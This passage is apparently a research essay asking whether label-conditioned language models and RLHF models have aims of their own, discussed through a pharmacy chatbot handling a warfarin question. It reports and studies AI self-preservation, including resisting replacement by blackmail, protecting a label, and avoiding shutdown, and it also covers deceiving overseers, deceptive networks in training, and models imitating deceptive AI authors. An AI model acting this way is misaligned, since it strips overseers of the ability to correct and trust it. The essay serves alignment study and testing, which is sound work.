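The argument supports at most a very small aim, that a particular word should stand for a particular thing. It doesn't show that a model that invents a name for a tablet schedule cares whether the patient follows the schedule. Lederman and Mahowald present the argument as some evidence that language models have attitudes, but they also have some sympathy with the response that the invented names don't mean anything.

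### Does a forecast move anything by itself?

On the transmitter view, the model's forecast resembles a belief, for example that approved replies to a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin tend to warn about bleeding. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a belief can cause action without an accompanying desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith defended the view, named after David Hume, that it can't. A patient may believe that combining the two drugs causes bleeding, but this belief leads her to avoid ibuprofen only if she wants not to bleed.

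Smith explains the difference between belief and desire partly through their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so the belief ought to change when the two differ, whereas with a desire the world ought to change. The standard illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), is a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket.

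Training changes a language model's probabilities to fit the text. During generation, the program instead writes text to fit the probabilities. The network computes its probabilities in the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from something outside it.

A Humean can locate the desire behind the model's reply outside the network. The network's output for the warfarin question is a list of probabilities. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team that builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another that builds the same model as a chatbot. The measuring team gets the same probabilities but no reply. A program that always chose the least probable token would turn even an excellent forecast into nonsense. The sampling rule turns the forecast into a reply, and the label determines which forecast the rule uses. Together they play the role of a desire, since the rule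 moves the system to act and the label supplies the desire's content. Engineers chose the rule and the hospital chose the label, so on this account the desire is real but belongs to them.

Other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, think that some beliefs can motivate on their own. Seeing that a friend is in danger may be enough to make a person act, and saying that the person also wanted to help may only restate the fact that they acted. Someone who accepts this could compare the sampling rule to the nerves between a speaker's brain and tongue, which are necessary for speech but are not among the speaker's motives. The rule is the same for every prompt and has nothing to do with medicine or patients. On this view, the forecast itself moves the system to warn the patient.

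The comparison is a good one, but the model's forecast is about which words follow a label, while the beliefs that philosophers think might motivate people are about what matters or what to do. An example is the belief that the patient is in danger and somebody should tell her. A con artist may know what a conscientious pharmacist would say next without being at all motivated to be conscientious. Naming the label GOOD doesn't make the forecast a belief about what matters, since a meaningless code would probably work as well.

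Anyone who claims that the model's own belief moves it would have to add that, by learning what approved replies have in common, the network has come to represent the patient's danger as a reason to warn her. That is possible. Goldstein and Levinstein review good evidence that language models represent facts their training never stated. In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and a second, smaller program could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. But a network can represent where the pieces are without wanting to win, and it could likewise represent a patient's danger without treating it as a reason to warn her.

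The Humean account also depends on the label staying outside the network. Suppose the hospital generates a million replies under GOOD and trains a second model on them without the label. The second model writes the same replies without being given a label, because the content that GOOD supplied is now in its parameters. If the label played part of the role of a desire in the first model, that role now belongs either to the second model's parameters or to the people who chose its training data, and we can't tell which from the replies. The hospital certainly has less control over the second model, since it could remove GOOD from the first model's prompts but can't easily remove its effect from the second.

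### The author the model imagines

On the transmitter view, the aims belong to the scorer's author, the trainer and the label setter. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests another possible source, whoever the model predicts is writing. The paper compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collected the training text from the world. To predict well, the model has to estimate things the camera doesn't show directly, including who wrote a text and in what circumstances. A prompt is evidence about these facts.

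The paper illustrates this with GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. With "ARC Technical Report" added in front, a reference to the Alignment Research Center, which works on that problem, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added words acted as a source label and made a text claiming success more probable. They didn't make the claim true, because a prompt can only specify what a text looks like. The label GOOD has the same limitation. It specifies that a scorer approved the reply, and the model fills in the kind of author who writes approved replies.

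For the warfarin question, the model may imitate a pharmacist, and it may also pick up the pharmacist's other traits, such as a professional tone or caution about lawsuits. The people who built the scorer and set the label didn't choose these traits, which could include aims. If a drug company's staff wrote many of the best-rated replies, the model may write as they would when conditioned on GOOD, with a mild preference for the company's products.

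The author may also be another AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the natural guess was that outstanding human players had played such a game, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The same inference applies to medical replies. Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of the replies in the corpus, and the scorer labels 60% of their replies and 10% of people's replies GOOD. AI systems then wrote 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%, of the replies labeled GOOD. If they wrote 30% of all the replies, they wrote 72% of those labeled GOOD.

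Raising the threshold for the GOOD label can have the same effect as adding AI text to the corpus. If the scorer approves only 6% of the AI replies and 0.1% of the human ones, AI wrote 76% of the replies labeled GOOD, even if it wrote just 5% of the corpus. A trainer who raises the threshold to get better advice may therefore get a model that imitates other chatbots more closely, including whatever aims they have.

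In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." When the researchers asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia. This suggests that the model had inferred from its own text that the author was an AI, though the researchers note that fine-tuning may have made this version of GPT-3.5 more likely to describe itself as one.

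The paper focuses mainly on the risks of far more capable systems. If someone conditions a model on a result that people are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to AI alignment within a year, the most probable explanation may be that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. The model would then write what it predicts such an AI would write. It could do this without being superintelligent itself and without any example of a deceptive superintelligence in its data. Similarly, a person who tried to do exactly what a malign AI would do would be dangerous to trust. The approach would be safe mainly in a world where dangerous AI systems were already unlikely.

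This is a remote concern for today's medical chatbots, but the structure of the argument is sound, and it undermines the assumption that a model without aims of its own must serve the people who run it. Even if the model is an honest forecaster and the hospital puts its label in front of every question, the model could still write what suits a third party unknown to the hospital.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes explicitly prompting for text by human authors. Developers could tag the training text with its date and web address, then request, for example, a page from a medical journal's site in 2015. This effectively combines a quality label with the source labels that CTRL used. The paper recommends tagging all training text truthfully, because a model trained on some false tags may treat the tag in any prompt as possibly false. Even an accurate tag doesn't guarantee that the page's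 author had good aims.

Chatbot developers mostly instead give the model a fixed character to write. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes pretrained models as predictive models of their training text and credits the idea to janus, Shanahan and others. It also describes a hypothetical future AI system in which the part of the network that estimates the author no longer takes every detail from the prompt, and some details have become fixed, such as that the author is a helpful and honest chatbot made by a particular company.

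A short description leaves much of a character undefined. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* asks the reader to imagine being an actor in 2022 who is cast as a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant", a description too vague to tell the actor much. OpenAI filled in some of the detail by having 40 contractors rank replies by how well they fitted such a part. A GOOD label in front of a medical question is even vaguer, and the model has to get the rest of the character from the people who wrote the replies the scorer approved.

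## What evidence would show that such a model has aims of its own?

A model that carries out its label setter's aims and a model with aims of its own can write identical replies, so ordinary replies can't show which one a hospital is running. The two should differ in less ordinary situations, and four questions pick these out:

1. Does a new label redirect the model's behaviour completely?
2. Does some preference persist under every label, and with no label at all?
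3. Does the model act to keep its label, or resist getting a new one?
4. Would the model act differently if its actions had different effects?

None of the experiments described so far on language models trained with quality labels was designed to answer these questions. The closest evidence comes from small game-playing models that condition on a return, and from language models trained without quality labels.

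### Does a new label redirect the model completely?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define what it means to redirect a decision-making process. Suppose Pac-Man, the character in the video game, stands next to a ghost. If he goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can reach a cherry or an apple. His program holds a value for each outcome, say 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, and picks the highest. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes him go right. The program is retargetable from death to fruit, because this one swap works for every set of values under which he would have chosen death. In general, a process is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling φ of its settings θ guarantees that

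p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

A program that picks death whatever the values are is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn".

A label is one such setting. If the hospital's chatbot warns the patient under GOOD and approves the dangerous combination under BAD, the label has retargeted it, as the transmitter view predicts. If the chatbot approved the combination under both labels, the label would not have retargeted it, and its preference would need another explanation.

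Passing this test is weak evidence, though. A program that ignores its settings and picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable from death to fruit, because it never favours death. A model with one fixed aim, to follow the label, would pass too. Complete redirection therefore rules out preferences that the label can't override, but it can't show that a model has no aims.

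What the label redirects also matters. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargeting over actions, such as the first move in a game, from retargeting over outcomes, such as the room the player has reached 1,000 steps later. They consider the first less worrying but less useful. A label on a single reply mostly redirects actions, in this case the words the model writes. An AI agent that books train tickets would be retargetable over outcomes if one label reliably led to a ticket and another to a refund, even after the buttons on the website had moved.

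Decision transformers, which take the desired return as their label, come closest to a direct test. Chen and colleagues found that actual returns closely followed the requested ones in several games. But *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the decision transformer's first layer gives most of its attention to tokens describing the current situation and little to those stating the requested return. Attention scores determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, so the label can influence the action less than the user expects.

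Joseph, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, looked inside a one-layer decision transformer. It moves around a grid towards a green square, which pays up to 1, while obstacles drift about at random. Walking into an obstacle or a wall pays −1 and ends the game. The requested return changed some of its behaviour but not all:

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
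| 0.90 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |

Joseph then switched off parts of the network one at a time. Without one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the model walked into obstacles when asked for a return of 0.90. When asked for −1, it entered the green square from above without the other head, and from the left without a later layer. So two parts of the network kept it out of the same square, depending on the direction of approach. This looks more like a set of learned rules, each linking a requested return and a view of the grid to a move, than a single aim of losing the game. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

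A sequel, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, describes a three-layer model that sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. It goes to the matching object when the requested reward is 0.90 and to the other object when it is 0. In one of the four layouts, the model with a requested reward of 0.90 turns back to look at the first object again before succeeding. With a requested reward of 0, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time in that layout. The network evidently has the information it needs to win under both requests, and the label changes how it uses that information. Korbak and colleagues made no systematic comparison of this kind for text.

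### Does anything stay the same under every label?

Joseph's model avoided walls at every requested return, even −1, which it could easily have got by hitting one. No label changed this preference, but it has an ordinary explanation. The program described each object to the network with code numbers, using 5 for the colour of a wall, 2 for an obstacle and 0 for an empty square. Multiplied by the network's learned weights, these numbers pushed the model away from a wall ahead with a strength of 3.17, but very slightly towards an obstacle. Joseph attributes the wall avoidance to this numbering. The training games may also have contained few collisions with walls, in which case avoiding them was simply a good prediction.

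A persistent tendency is evidence of an aim only if the training data don't account for it. Suppose 2% of the replies in the hospital's data recommend one pharmacy, whether the replies are labeled GOOD, BAD or not at all. If the trained model recommends that pharmacy 2% of the time in every mode, it is predicting well. If it does so 6% of the time in every mode, on new questions of the same kind, the extra four percentage points come from the network rather than the data.

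Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem gives another reason for caution. When more outcomes lie on one side of a choice, a retargetable process will take that side under most of its settings. For example, if Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, there are six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes. Death gets the highest value in only two of them, so he avoids the ghost in the other four, even if he doesn't value survival for its own sake. A tester who tried only the labels for the cherry and the apple would wrongly conclude that Pac-Man cares about staying alive, and would have to try the label for death to discover the mistake.

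*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about default behaviour in language models. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For some models, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios based on articles had matching documents in the synthetic data, but those based on textbooks did not.

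| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. On the article questions, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. Later training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one.

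Nobody at the laboratory chose the 45% rate. Text about AI accounts for part of it, because the rate fell to 31% when the researchers removed most of that text. The models still differed after identical later training, so whoever trains a model last doesn't determine everything it does. The safety examples in that later training were mostly about misuse and toxic language, and the training might have removed more of the difference if they had covered deception and power-seeking. But Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how the model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A model with no aims could learn from stories that AI assistants deceive people, and answer accordingly.

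The result probably carries over to the default mode of a labelled model, which also depends on what the unlabelled text contains. The model's behaviour under GOOD depends on the scorer. If the scorer grades writing quality, a well-written story about a treacherous AI gets GOOD, and conditioning on that label will not exclude what the model learns from the story.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., OpenAI, March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences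 were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

On tests less like the training documents, the differences between the copies no longer followed a clear pattern. The two copies trained on documents about AI scored about the same on five of seven conversational tests, which covered deception, sabotage of oversight and blackmail, among other things. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on bad examples did better. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents, perhaps because any reading about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more salient. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

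This second study deserves more weight on the question of aims, because an aim should show up in actions and not only in answers to questions about imaginary AI systems. It is still weak evidence that documents can't instil an aim. OpenAI's researchers note that 340 million tokens may be too few, and Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion. The second study's tests also measure misbehaviour, so a model could persistently pursue a harmless goal and pass them all.

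### Would the model protect its label?

If a model has an aim that GOOD serves, it has a reason to keep GOOD in place that a mere transmitter lacks. Similarly, a pharmacist who cared about patients would object if a manager tried to make her stop caring. None of the studies of labelled models described earlier tested whether a model would try to keep GOOD in place.

One test needs no new training. In Korbak and colleagues' code experiments, the model could write labels itself before each new line. Suppose that in files left out of training, 30% of the lines that follow a BAD line are GOOD. A good predictor should switch from BAD to GOOD at the same rate. If the model switched 45% of the time, and also switched from GOOD to BAD less often than the files do, it would be drifting towards GOOD for reasons that the data don't explain. Errors that build up over a long text could cause the same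 drift, so this result would justify looking further but wouldn't prove that the model has aims of its own.

A stronger version gives an AI agent access to the settings file that contains its label and tells it that someone is about to change the label. The control is the same notice about a trivial setting, such as the font size. If the agent intervenes more often to keep its label than to keep the font size, whether the label is GOOD or BAD, it would be hard to describe as a transmitter.

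The nearest existing tests put an AI character in a story. In one of Tice and colleagues' questions, the model has to design its successor and choose between the developers' goals and its own. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model faces replacement and has a way to pressure a person. Here the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. But these tests only describe a threat in words, and the web has many stories in which a threatened AI fights back, so a model that resists may be predicting how the story continues. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would protect its own label.

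### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as an agent would, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

In the main example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice made the mouse slip three quarters of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left. To find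 out what the mouse is after, an experimenter can also give it cheese wherever it stands. The mouse would then stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position had mattered only as a means to the cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, since nothing in it changes after training.

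Conditional training fits this pattern. If the hospital replaces the clinicians' scorer with the patients' scorer and retrains, replies under GOOD change, so the whole process responds to how replies affect scores. If instead ibuprofen became safe to take with warfarin, but the old texts and grades stayed the same, replies under GOOD would still warn about bleeding. The process pursues scores, and the patient's health affects it only to the extent that somebody regrades the replies. This is close to the transmitter view.

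The verdict on the finished model is less certain for a language model than for a thermostat, because a language model can read about a change and adapt to it without retraining. Suppose the prompt says that patients see only the first sentence of each reply, and the model moves its warning to the front. A model that predicts what a careful pharmacist would write might do the same. To tell whose aim it is, a tester has to change the label and see whether the model adapts towards a result that fits the new label. If it does, the aim belongs to the character that the label selects. If the model adapts towards the same result under every label, the aim is more plausibly the network's.

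Kenton and colleagues also warn that their method's results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out a real decision, the method can misclassify that decision's direct effects as decisions. An investigator who studies the chatbot's replies but leaves out the hospital's choice of label could therefore identify the chatbot as an agent when the hospital made the decision.

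### Does RLHF only select a condition?

All four tests would be more informative if we knew how labelling compares with ordinary RLHF. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes one possibility, which it calls the RLHF conditioning hypothesis: a model after RLHF still predicts text, and training has only fixed the condition it predicts under, as though an invisible label stood in front of every prompt. The alternative is that RLHF has turned the predictor into an agent that pursues reward or something else. The paper calls the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and ranks it among the main open questions. This matters in practice because developers can look for a safer condition if the hypothesis is true, but changing the condition won't stop an agent from pursuing its goal.

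One proposed test uses a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the user's text and adjusted by training while the network stays frozen. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each contain about 82,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions of parameters in the network. If a soft prompt can make the original pretrained model behave like its RLHF version on every kind of prompt, then RLHF added little that conditioning could not have supplied. None of the studies described so far includes a result from this test.

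Neither finding a soft prompt nor failing to find one would be decisive. The search may fail because the training was poor or because RLHF taught the model a new skill, and neither would make the model an agent. A successful soft prompt need not resemble any text, so it may push the network into a strange state instead of giving it evidence about what it is reading.

A special label token enters the network as a single learned vector, so it is already close to a soft prompt of length one. A model pretrained with labels therefore passes the soft-prompt test almost automatically. Quark is the more informative case. The test there would be to freeze the original GPT-2 and see whether a soft prompt can make it write as Quark does under its top label.

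### Does training produce a predictor or an agent?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues, mainly on grounds of simplicity, about which outcome training favours. A network that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal. Given that model, the goal "predict the next token" takes very little extra to encode, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A deceptive network can have any simple long-term goal and work out during training that good behaviour serves that goal. Simplicity therefore favours deception over an honest but complicated goal, but gives it much less of an advantage over prediction.

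The paper identifies a gap in this argument. A predictor also needs a description of how its data was collected, while a deceptive network could do without one, since it can work out whatever description serves its goal. The paper suggests keeping data collection as simple as possible. Quality labels make it more complicated, because the network now has to predict what a particular scorer approved, including that scorer's quirks. However, describing how someone scraped the web may not be any simpler than describing how someone graded replies.

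Two further considerations favour prediction:

- Knowing that it is a model in training helps a network only a little with predicting web text, and a network can't deceive its trainers without knowing this. In a comment on the paper, Jacob Pfau objected that such knowledge becomes more useful as developers curate their data more heavily. Evan Hubinger, one of its authors, agreed that it helps in pretraining but thought it helps much less there than in reinforcement learning. Labels probably strengthen Pfau's point, since they are traces of the curation.
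- Next-token prediction rewards nothing beyond the next token, while deception needs a goal that extends into the future. But a network that predicts people must be able to represent long-term planning, and later training could put that machinery to other uses.

RLHF could produce a model with aims of its own in two ways. If the course of training matters a great deal, the model might start by predicting a helpful person, and training might gradually remove everything except that person's goal-seeking. If the course matters little, and training finds the simplest network that scores well, the model might end up with a simple goal because an RLHF model has to store its condition in its parameters. A complicated condition might take more room than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward.

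Labelled pretraining looks safer on both counts, though this is an inference. The network still has to predict BAD and unlabelled passages, so training can't reduce it to a single character. For RLHF, the paper similarly recommends mixing in ordinary pretraining or adding a KL penalty so that the model can still predict text in general. The label also supplies part of the condition from outside, although the network must still store what GOOD means. Quark loses some of this protection because the model trains on its own writing in later rounds.

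### An experiment that could separate the views

A modest experiment could combine the tests. Researchers would write a program to generate about 300 million tokens of short pharmacy conversations, as much as O'Brien and colleagues used. Each conversation ends with an assistant pressing one of two buttons, "Send warning" or "Close case". When the patient is at risk, the conversation gets the label GOOD if the assistant sends the warning and BAD if it closes the case to shorten the queue. A random tenth of the conversations get no label. Since the researchers generate the data, they know exactly how often each button follows each label.

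They would continue training a pretrained model with a few billion parameters on these conversations, and train a second copy with RLHF using the same scorer. The training conversations would not mention labels or faulty buttons, because a hidden aim should show most clearly in situations missing from the training data.

The test conversations would include a notice that the two buttons are wired the wrong way round today. Others would say that the label is about to change, and offer a box to tick that keeps the current settings. The accounts predict different results:

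| Account | Swapped buttons, after GOOD | Swapped buttons, after BAD | Label about to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned which button follows which label | Presses "Send warning", which closes the case | Presses "Close case", which sends a warning | Treats it like a change of font |
| The label selects a character with a goal | Presses "Close case", so the patient gets the warning | Presses "Send warning", so the case closes | Reacts as such characters do in ordinary text |
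| The network has an aim of its own | Presses whichever button serves that aim | Leans towards the same result as after GOOD | Protects the label that serves the aim |

The first two rows are compatible with the transmitter view, and the second would show that a label can pass on a goal as well as a habit. The third would be evidence against that view. The RLHF copy has no label to change, but swapping the buttons would show whether it adapts as the labelled model does under GOOD. If it did, that would be evidence against the claim that only RLHF gives a model aims.

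The experiment also needs a model known to have an aim. Researchers could take another copy and reward it, whatever its label, for steering patients to one pharmacy, then have colleagues who don't know this run the same kinds of tests. If the tests miss the planted aim, finding none in the other models would mean very little.
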